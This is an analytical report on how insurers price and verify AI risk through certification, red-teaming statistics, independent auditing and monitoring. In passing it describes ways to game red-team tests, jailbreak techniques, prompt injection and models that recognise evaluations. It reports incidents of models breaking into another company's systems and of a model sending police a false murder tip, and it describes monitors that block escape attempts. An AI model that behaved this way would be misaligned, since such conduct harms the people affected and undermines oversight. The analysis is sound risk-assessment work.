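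The evidence in insurers' favour comes partly from people with commercial interests in insurance. The Geneva Association's members are chief executives of insurance companies, and employees of Coalition and Allianz Commercial, which are business partners, wrote parts of its report. Trout completed the research behind his reply before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but he also consulted for it, according to an author note in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Dattani and Kvist. His co-authors on *Underwriting the Agent Economy* include two of that company's founders, as well as employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Romanosky is an author of both that work and the Geneva Association report, so the two are not fully independent. Schwarcz and Wolff are academics, but they have argued for their view in earlier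 work and have reputations to protect.

Both sides agree that lawyers can limit what insurers learn from attacks. Trout writes that suppressing investigators' findings "actively hampers institutional learning", and Pain and Romanosky confirm that incident responders have reasons not to write down their advice or produce formal reports. Their admission is more credible because an insurers' association published it. An insurer may therefore pay for hundreds of attacks without learning which missing safeguard let the attackers in, and so which safeguards deserve a discount. Trout, like Schwarcz and Wolff, wants laws that force companies to disclose more.

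## What insurers of AI systems now ask for and test

Insurers of artificial intelligence have even fewer informative past claims than cyber insurers, and many have not decided whether to cover the risk at all. For *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 report from the research institute RAND, Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined insurers' filings with US state regulators. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses and some explicitly cover them, but most sell policies that do not mention AI, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. The same insurer may treat AI losses differently in different lines of business.

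### Silence, exclusions and dedicated cover

Much of the concern is about AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision, such as a customer service bot that can issue refunds. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Companies with these policies may be covered, but they may also face disputes over wording that predates the technology. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. CSIS describes a review of the incident that advised security chiefs to check how their own policies define a "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does.

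Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office drafted the exclusions, and its forms are used in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but Romanosky and Robinson had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer Berkley's exclusion is broad enough to rule out a claim from an executive whom shareholders sue for exaggerating the company's AI abilities. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

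If an insurance policy doesn't mention AI or excludes it entirely, a company that tests its agents thoroughly pays the same premium as one that never tests them. An exclusion can still encourage care, because the company has to pay for any AI-related losses itself.

Dedicated AI cover exists but is small. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Armilla, a specialist, offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. The largest AI developers face much bigger losses. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has warned investors that a catastrophic incident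 could exceed what insurers can cover.

Demand is also uncertain, which matters because discounts and conditions of cover influence only companies that want the insurance. In a Geneva Association survey cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, over 90% of business leaders said they needed cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But Neil Kessler, the chief executive of CRC Specialty, thinks it may take real losses to sell such policies (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

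### Conditions of cover are easier to find than discounts

Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern their use of AI and makes the answers a condition of cover. Munich Re evaluates some models itself. It agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the model falls short in use. AXA XL offers its AI cover only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not to those that just use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can more easily check a company's safety work when the company controls the model.

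AIUC offers the clearest sign that prices vary with safety. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a newsletter profile, describes its insurance as "priced on the audit". In StackAware's *Insuring AI in an agentic future*, Emil Bender Lassen, the head of AIUC's standard, discussed how the standard affects the insurance rate. But AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require companies to take certain steps to get certified, which is a condition rather than a discount.

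Outsiders cannot look up how much a better audit lowers the premium. When Romanosky and Robinson wrote, insurers had filed no standalone AI policies in the admitted market, where they generally must submit policy forms and prices to state regulators. Researchers used such filings to study how cyber insurers set prices, but they cannot yet do the same for standalone AI insurance. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* was still recommending that insurers offer discounts for better safeguards, which suggests that such discounts are not yet standard practice.

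### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, in 2025. The standard has 51 requirements and 130 detailed controls, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Half of the controls are mandatory, and whether the rest apply depends on what the agent does. The controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. To limit false answers, for instance, AIUC-1 calls for filters that check whether a source supports an answer, and citations that users can see.

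Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the company's agent, policies and safeguards with the standard, and the company fixes any gaps. AIUC then attacks the system that customers use, with thousands of simulated attempts to make it leak data, give false answers or misuse its tools. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and judges whether the company meets the standard. Auditors have to examine code, settings and activity logs, according to Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited to carry out these audits.

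The certificate lasts a year. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and may update the standard at the same time. The auditor checks all the controls again each year.

AIUC-1 is harder to satisfy with paperwork than many of the schemes in earlier sections. Pennsylvania's safety committees could keep their discount without fixing a hazard, and International Control Services got its cyber policy with a wrong answer on a form. An agent cannot pass AIUC's technical tests through paperwork alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that AIUC-1 also sets minimum scores, whereas the main competing standards require or recommend tests without setting a pass mark. The paper discloses its AIUC authors' conflict of interest.

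Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a company can decide which of its systems to certify. It could certify a simple agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that issues refunds. An insurer should therefore limit any discount to the agent, tools and model version that AIUC tested. Zeltser adds that a company can satisfy some of the controls that rely on judgement, such as those on safety and harm to society, with documents alone.

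### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1 certification. ElevenLabs says its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement omits the insurer's name, the coverage limit, the premium and the share of tests the agents failed. It therefore shows that certification can help a company get insurance, but not whether better test results lower the premium.

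ElevenLabs's certification also does not show that insurance made its agents safer. The company says it had built in safeguards from the beginning, including its own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the agents fail). Such companies are the kind that would volunteer for certification, so a low number of claims among certified companies could reflect self-selection. AIUC could show what certification changed by publishing the failure rate before and after a company fixed its gaps.

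Certification may require little work from ElevenLabs' customers. Companies that build agents on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, says the Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified its enquiry agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. If the platform's safeguards work well, this is an easy way to spread them. But an insurer that gave every such customer a discount would mostly be rewarding their choice of supplier.

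### Who tests the tester

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Before testing a company, it also helps fix the gaps it finds, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The outside auditors provide some independence, but AIUC accredits them, and the company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor, so an auditor known for being strict could lose business.

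Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares it to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. ElevenLabs also has a conflict because it helps shape the standard's requirements for voice agents. It knows the technology well, but it benefits if the standard requires safeguards it already has.

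AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar case for compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would stand to lose their own capital if they misjudged the risk.

How well this works depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Kvist describes "leading insurers" as offering the cover to certified companies, which suggests that other firms pay at least part of the claims. Companies that arrange policies for insurers often earn a commission on each premium, sometimes with a share of the profit. Suppose a poorly protected agent brings in a $100,000 premium but $110,000 in expected claims. A firm that earns a 15% commission and a tenth of the insurer's profit would gain $15,000 in commission and lose $2,500 of its profit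 share, while the insurer would lose $22,500. The firm would still have a reason to approve the agent, at least until the insurer noticed the losses and ended the partnership.

These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that an insurer relying on AIUC-1 should consider requiring AIUC to pay a fixed share of every claim, or hiring another company to retest a random sample of certified agents. Retesting would reveal lenient certification much sooner than claims would.

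### Calculating a premium from tests

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a formula for pricing AI insurance before there is much claims data:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the average cost of an incident. An insurer can estimate it partly from similar incidents without AI, since a leaked customer record costs about the same whether a person or an AI leaked it. Red-teaming helps show how bad the worst cases could be. Probability is the chance of an incident each time someone uses the system. The insurer estimates it by testing the system under realistic conditions. Exposure is how much the company uses the system, ideally measured from usage data rather than revenue.

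The next two terms adjust the result for the system's safeguards and for its industry, since the same mistake can do more damage at a bank than in a warehouse. The accumulation loading is an extra charge in case one cause, such as a fault in a widely used model, produces claims from many customers at once.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary bank's customer service agent.

| Term | Value | Result so far |
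|---|---|---|
| Severity | $4,000 per incident | |
| Probability | 1 incident per 100,000 conversations | |
| Exposure | 1,000,000 conversations a year | $40,000 |
| System specifications | 0.9, for strong safeguards | $36,000 |
| Sector | 1.3, for banking | $46,800 |
| Accumulation loading | 1.2 | $56,160 |
| Profit margin | 10%, so divide by 0.9 | $62,400 |

Without the adjustment for safeguards, the bank would pay $69,333, so the adjustment saves it about $6,900. If testing showed that the agent caused half as many incidents, the premium would fall by $31,200. A discount for measured results therefore gives the bank a much stronger incentive than a discount for a list of safeguards.

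An insurer that bases premiums on test results and also gives discounts for safety features has to avoid counting the same improvement twice. If a new filter halves incidents in testing, the formula already halves the premium, and a further 10% off for having the filter would be too much. The separate discount makes more sense for features that tests measure poorly. One example in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Some defences work by recognising such instructions and can miss a clever attack, while a technique called CaMeL separates the agent's instructions from outside data, which guarantees some protection by design. Two agents could therefore pass the same test even though one is much easier to attack in a new way.

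The hardest step is turning test results into a probability of claims. In the example, the agent might give a wrong answer in 1% of conversations, and one wrong answer in 1,000 might lead to a claim. Testing can measure the error rate, but only experience with real customers can establish how often errors lead to claims. If one wrong answer in 500 led to a claim instead, the correct premium would be $124,800. An insurer could still use tests to decide that one agent deserves a lower premium than another, but it could badly misprice both.

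The accumulation loading limits how much a customer can save through its own efforts. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of business use, and a bank cannot fix a fault in a model it rents. Trout and his co-authors therefore suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by such faults for now. This would reduce the loading but leave the bank without cover for those losses.

The formula also omits the insurer's running costs. If testing the bank's agent cost the insurer $15,000 a year, that would be more than twice the insurer's $6,240 profit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that thorough checks are too burdensome for many customers and predicts that automation will make them cheaper.

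### What nuclear plants and building codes can show

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* supports safety-based pricing with examples from other kinds of insurance. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' assessments of a plant's safety. This is a useful model for AI insurers because it relies on expert assessment rather than a long claims record. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for an insurer to learn much from a plant's own claims.

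For the same reason, it would be very hard to show that the price differences prevented accidents. Nuclear operators also face strict government regulation and could lose an expensive plant in an accident, so they have strong reasons to be careful whatever their premium. A study would need to compare otherwise similar plants that faced different price incentives, and Trout and his co-authors do not cite one. Their figure of up to 25% for cyber discounts has the same limitation.

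Their other main precedent is the Insurance Services Office's grading of American communities. Under one schedule, the office gives each community up to 105.5 points for its fire service, water supply and emergency communications. Under another, it uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to judge how well a community adopts and enforces building codes. Property insurers charge less in communities with better grades.

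Trout and his co-authors write that these discounts exist "because the schedules work", and cite a finding that adopting up-to-date building codes brings $11 in benefits for every $1 of cost. But that figure measures the value of the codes, not the effect of the discounts. It would be the same if every town had adopted the codes because state law required it.

The discount's effect is also indirect, because the town does the work and property owners get the lower premiums. If a better grade saved 5,000 households $60 each a year, the combined $300,000 a year might persuade voters to pay for a new fire engine, but only if they knew about the saving. Researchers could look for this effect wherever premiums fall at fixed points on the scale. If discounts motivate towns, those just short of a better grade should improve more than those that have just reached one.

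Electrical safety raises a similar problem. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that insurers helped to found in 1894, introduced a standard in 1996 for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. The US electrical code began requiring the device in 1999, and it spread because of that requirement, not because of a discount. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell by 27% between 1996 and 2019, from over 63,000 a year to about 46,000. Some of this improvement may be due to the device, but homes and appliances also changed in many other ways during that period.

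### The missing link between safety practices and claims

No public claims data yet link any AI safety practice to lower losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes data on the cost of AI incidents as scarce and lists "which controls actually reduce losses" among the things insurers should learn from early audits.

The public data that exist mostly concern other problems. According to Hinton, Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 generative AI incidents and found that 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of the 249 lawsuits they examined, 60% were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that use AI in their business barely appear in either set. These companies are the main customers for policies like AIUC's. Public databases also rarely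 record what an incident cost. To judge a safeguard, researchers would also need to know how many companies had it and never had an incident.

An insurer could use its own records to fill these gaps, but it would need many customers. Suppose 2% of companies without a certificate make a claim each year, and certification reduces this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single year, an insurer would need about 10,800 customers in each group, even if the two groups were otherwise identical. Pooling records would help if insurers recorded the same safeguards and types of loss in the same way. But if models and attacks change every few months, some safeguards could be out of date by the time insurers learned whether they reduced claims.

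## Tying discounts to red-teaming results

Until claims data show which AI safety practices work, an insurer can base discounts on red-teaming. It can give a discount to any customer that has run a red-team exercise, or set the discount according to what the testers found.

A discount for red-teaming regardless of the results is easy to run but barely separates safe customers from risky ones. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to trick each of two banks' customer service agents into revealing account details. They succeed 30 times with one agent and never with the other. Both banks get the same discount, and the bank with the weaker agent keeps it even if it fixes nothing. A bank that wants only the discount will hire the cheapest tester it can find.

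A discount for the result gives the first bank a reason to fix its agent but, unlike a discount for the exercise, also a reason to hide what the testers found. Before tying a discount to results, an insurer needs to know how much a good result shows about a customer's risk and how easily the customer could get one without reducing that risk.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

If attacks on an agent succeed 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An insurer that sees all 300 fail can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that the same confidence takes 2,995 attempts without a success for a rate of 0.1%, and 29,956 for 0.01%.

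Suppose the agent has 100,000 conversations a year and 0.1% of them are attacks. At a success rate of 1%, one of those 100 attacks would succeed in an average year. The true figure could be much lower, since an agent that nobody can break would also pass the test.

This estimate assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones, but criminals copy what works. If one of the 300 test attacks succeeds and criminals choose among the 300 at random, 100 attacks a year will produce about one success every three years. If someone posts the successful attack online, criminals may use it in all 100.

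The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty basic attacks with ten rewordings each provide less information than 300 different attacks. Under a rough correction that Kaur describes, a modest correlation of 0.1 between rewordings makes the 300 attempts equivalent to about 158 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.9%. If an expert adapts each message to the agent's last reply, the whole conversation counts as one attempt.

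A contract must therefore define what counts as an attempt. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a refusal in four of 328 test cases, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out what share of the responses were harmful, which is what matters to users. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and tests.

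The number of tests in each category matters more than the total. The 5,835 tests behind ElevenLabs's insurance policy covered 14 categories, an average of about 417 each. Even if all the tests were independent and no attack succeeded, the true attack success rate in a category could be as high as 0.7%.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. A fixed list of prompts that rarely causes harm might need about 4,400 failed attempts to provide equally strong evidence. But if the team broke 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe one, and its failure would be weak evidence that the system is safe. An insurer can estimate both percentages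 only by trying the team on systems whose weaknesses the insurer already knows.

### How a customer can pass without reducing its risk

A customer that chooses and pays its own tester can pick one whose attacks rarely work. A company that reports its own results has even more freedom. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI also lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%, and said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. The new figures may well be more accurate, but an insurer that priced a policy on them would want someone else to run the test.

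A customer can also narrow the scope of the tests, for example by letting testers question the agent but not use its power to issue refunds, or by limiting each test to a single message. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an agent that refuses a harmful request at first will often comply by the tenth message, so 300 short tests may reveal little about long conversations.

A company can also fix only the known test cases. Suppose nine of 300 attacks succeed, and the company adds a filter that blocks the exact wording of those nine. If the tester repeats the same 300 attacks, none will succeed, but new attacks may still succeed about 3% of the time. Kaur cites published attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or presenting it as role-play.

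The version of an agent that passes red-teaming may not be the version the company uses. A company could test its agent with strict filters and loosen them a week later because customers complain. It might also switch to its supplier's newest model without realising that the old result no longer applies.

A company that can retake the test in private and submit only its best result can earn a discount without making its agent any safer. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the agent has about a 5% chance of withstanding all 300 attacks in a test. Over ten such tests, its chance of at least one perfect result is about 40%.

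A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models in research cited by *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

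### A better score from declining more questions

Sometimes a score improves for a genuine reason the insurer did not intend to reward. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. It divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. In November 2026, the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

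Suppose two models have equal knowledge, and each answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first answers 236 of the remaining 400 incorrectly, a rate of 59%. The second answers only 16 of them incorrectly, a rate of 4%, because it declines to answer most of them, far more than the first does.

An insurer has good reason to prefer the second model, because a wrong answer is more likely to cause a claim than "I don't know". But a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the ranking, at 8%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that improvement therefore came from fewer wrong guesses, not from new knowledge.

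If a bank's agent refuses most requests during a test, the bank gets a lower premium for an agent that is of little use to its customers. Once it has the discount, the bank will be tempted to make the agent refuse less often. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts both missed attacks and blocked harmless requests as errors. An insurer could do the same by mixing ordinary requests into the test and giving the discount only if the agent completes, say, 90% of them.

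Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that adds points for correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones. Declining a question leaves the score unchanged, so a model that declines everything gets zero. In the example above, the cautious model would score 58 and the one that guesses would score 36.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on testers paid by the customers they test comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution over three visits and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

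Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system in which each plant's auditor was chosen at random and received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

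Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of particulate (soot and dust) readings were above the legal limit. In repeat checks at the same plants, 59% were. Auditors had apparently been inventing readings just low enough to pass. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
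| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the drop.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison group. J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group influenced it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

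Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants responded most because honest audits put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power and water in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

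The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the audited plants just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed price.

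### Contract terms for an honest test

The Gujarat results suggest that an insurer should assign the tester instead of letting the customer choose. It could draw one at random from an approved list and pay a fixed fee out of the premium. A higher fee without checks would probably achieve little, because the tester could keep the money and do the same work as before.

The insurer should also have another team retest a random sample of agents, including any with an AIUC-1 certificate. If it retests one in five and the retests always catch faked results, a customer who fakes a result has a 20% chance of being caught. That is just above the 17% needed to make honesty the better choice in the first section's example.

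Testers should earn a bonus when their results match the repeat tests, as in Gujarat. Paying them for each weakness they find would encourage them to report trivial ones. But red-team results vary more by chance than pollution readings do. If an agent's true success rate is 1%, one honest tester could easily succeed once in 300 attempts and another five times. An insurer should therefore judge testers by their average accuracy over many agents. It could also include a few agents with planted weaknesses to see which testers find them.

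The attacks should stay secret, and testers should replace them regularly. An insurer could publish a few as examples and compare customers' results on the published and secret ones. Artificial Analysis makes this comparison for its factual questions. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average score was 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones, so there was no sign that developers had trained their models on the public questions. If customers did much better on the published attacks than on the secret ones, that would suggest they were fixing known cases.

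*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* recommends repeating red-team tests, especially after a structural change to the system. A contract could require a new test when a company changes the model, gives the agent a new tool, connects it to new data or loosens a filter. Small edits to the agent's instructions are harder to classify. Retesting after each one would be too expensive, so the insurer could accept these edits until the next scheduled test.

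Customers also need time to repair what testers find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes two rounds of auditing with a repair period between them. Customers that fix the problems keep their terms, and the others may pay more or lose their cover. If only the second round affects the price, a customer has less to fear from a thorough first round and more reason to give testers full access. The second round should use new attacks of the same kinds, so that customers can't pass just by blocking the exact wording of the old ones.

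The discount should then depend on the second result. The table continues the example of an agent that faces 100 attacks a year, on the assumption that each successful attack costs the insurer $20,000.

| Independent attempts | Successful attacks | Upper limit on success rate (95% confidence) | Expected yearly cost at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | $20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | $2,000 |
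| 3,000 | 5 | 0.35% | $7,000 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 0.77% | $15,000 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1.4% | $27,000 |

Prices based on the upper limit would reward customers for more thorough testing. A company whose testers had no successes in 300 attempts would pay more than one whose testers had 15 in 3,000, because the insurer knows much less about its agent. But most customers couldn't afford a price based on the full upper limit, so an insurer might base the price on a figure between the limit and the rate the testers observed.

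The steps cannot be very fine, because Kaur calculates that reliably detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 attempts on each version of an agent. But a single large step has the same weakness as a flat rebate for passing an audit, so several moderate steps are a reasonable compromise. If results bunch just on the cheaper side of each step, as the auditors' readings did below Gujarat's pollution limit, the insurer should suspect its testers.

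### What honest testing costs

These terms are expensive. If one round of testing costs $15,000, two rounds a year plus a repeat test for one customer in five would cost an average of $33,000 per customer, over half of the $62,400 annual premium in the previous section's example. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that early customers will accept a heavy audit burden in exchange for cover and the trust it brings. Companies that build agents on the same platform could share tests of its common safeguards and pay separately only for tests of their own tools and settings.

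Thorough testing also requires access, which creates risks. A tester learns how to break the agent, and criminals could learn the same from a leaked report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends meaningfully lower premiums for customers that give testers deeper access, which would help compensate those customers for the risks.

Testing for the rarest failures takes more attempts than is practical. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts with no failures, three times what Kaur treats as a practical maximum. An insurer worried about a rare but ruinous loss should rely on other protections, such as a limit on how much money the agent can move.

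### Whether test results predict incidents

An honest, well-designed test could still measure something that has little to do with insurance claims. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives insurers little reassurance that test results predict claims. Even *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says insurers still have to learn which testing methods are most predictive.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when the share of successful attacks is a valid measure of a system's safety. Kaur summarises its answer as "rarely", at least for comparisons between systems. If one tester tries to extract customers' addresses and another tries to make the agent swear, a success rate of 2% in the first test may be much worse than 10% in the second. An insurer can reduce this problem by giving every policyholder in an industry the same kinds of test, but the results still wouldn't show how often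 real attackers succeed.

Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. On one similarity measure, the test prompts averaged 0.18 with each other but 0.057 with the real messages. Most real users are not attacking the chatbot, so this gap does not prove that the tests are unrealistic. The right comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Insurers could build one from the incidents their customers report.

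Insurers could also check test results against later incidents, as McLeod checked safety audits against injuries. Suppose 1% of customers with the best results and 3% of those with the worst have an incident each year. An insurer would need about 770 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The insurer should include customers that failed the test or turned down the discount, and repeat the check once the discount is in place.

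## Tying discounts to monitoring of AI systems in use

A red-team result can become outdated when a company changes its agent. Monitoring software can record what the agent does between tests and raise an alert when something looks wrong. An insurer could base a discount on whether the company has installed this software, how many problems the software detects, or how quickly the company acts on them.

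If insurers gave a discount just for having monitoring software, two banks would get the same discount even if one stopped far more of its AI agent's harmful actions. Suppose both banks use software that covers 90% of the agent's actions and flags 80% of the harmful ones among them. At the first bank, staff step in soon enough after 75% of those alerts, so the bank stops 54% of harmful actions. At the second, alerts go to a mailbox that staff check once a week, so they step in soon enough only 10% of the time and the bank stops about 7%.

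Software can also respond without waiting for staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors the company's models during tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay between an alert and a response, but only for problems the program detects, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

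### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a police website that collects tips from the public.

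Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Detecting the tip took 72 days, and reporting it took another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip because the website had recorded it as spam and it never reached investigators.

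The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) describes the tip as one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed together, some of them on government websites. Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact". They happened during the company's own tests and internal use, so they are weak evidence of how often agents at insured businesses cause losses.

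But Anthropic would have met an insurance contract's requirement to report incidents within ten days of discovering them. Almost nine-tenths of the delay came before the discovery, and deadlines that start at discovery, which are common, give a company no reason to look harder for incidents.

Slow detection is much more expensive when an agent repeats its mistake. If a fault makes a shop's agent pay 50 wrong refunds a day at $40 each, the shop loses $2,000 if it notices after one day and $144,000 after 72 days. The shop may not notice the fault quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a failing agent often keeps running normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

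### What model and cloud providers could report

Trout and his co-authors propose that insurers get telemetry, the data a running system sends automatically, from the companies that supply AI models and cloud computing. These providers already hold much of what an insurer wants to know, and cyber insurers have made similar arrangements with cloud companies. The table shows most of the signals listed in the paper and some of the ways an insurer could misread them.

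| Signal | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company changed models after its last red-team test | The company may have changed its instructions or tools instead, which also affects risk |
| Provider's content filter on or off | A safeguard the company promised is not running | The company may use a better filter of its own |
| Requests the provider blocked | Attackers or users are trying to misuse the agent | The provider may have made its filter stricter, and a low count may mean the filter misses attacks |
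| Tool use | How often the agent moves money, runs code or changes records | A busy company has high counts, and one large payment can matter more than 1,000 small ones |
| Human approvals | People review risky actions as planned | Staff may approve everything without reading it |
| Topics of the agent's answers | A customer service agent has started giving financial advice | Answers on a permitted topic can still be wrong |
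| How often the company replaces its access keys | A stolen key would soon stop working | Replacement does not help if staff share the new key carelessly |

Some of these signals would be a bad basis for a discount. If an insurer charged less to companies with few blocked requests, a company could qualify by switching off the provider's filter. The insurer would do better to ask the company about an unusual number, and to compare it with those of similar companies using the same model in the same week. If the provider has tightened its filter, blocked requests should rise at all of them.

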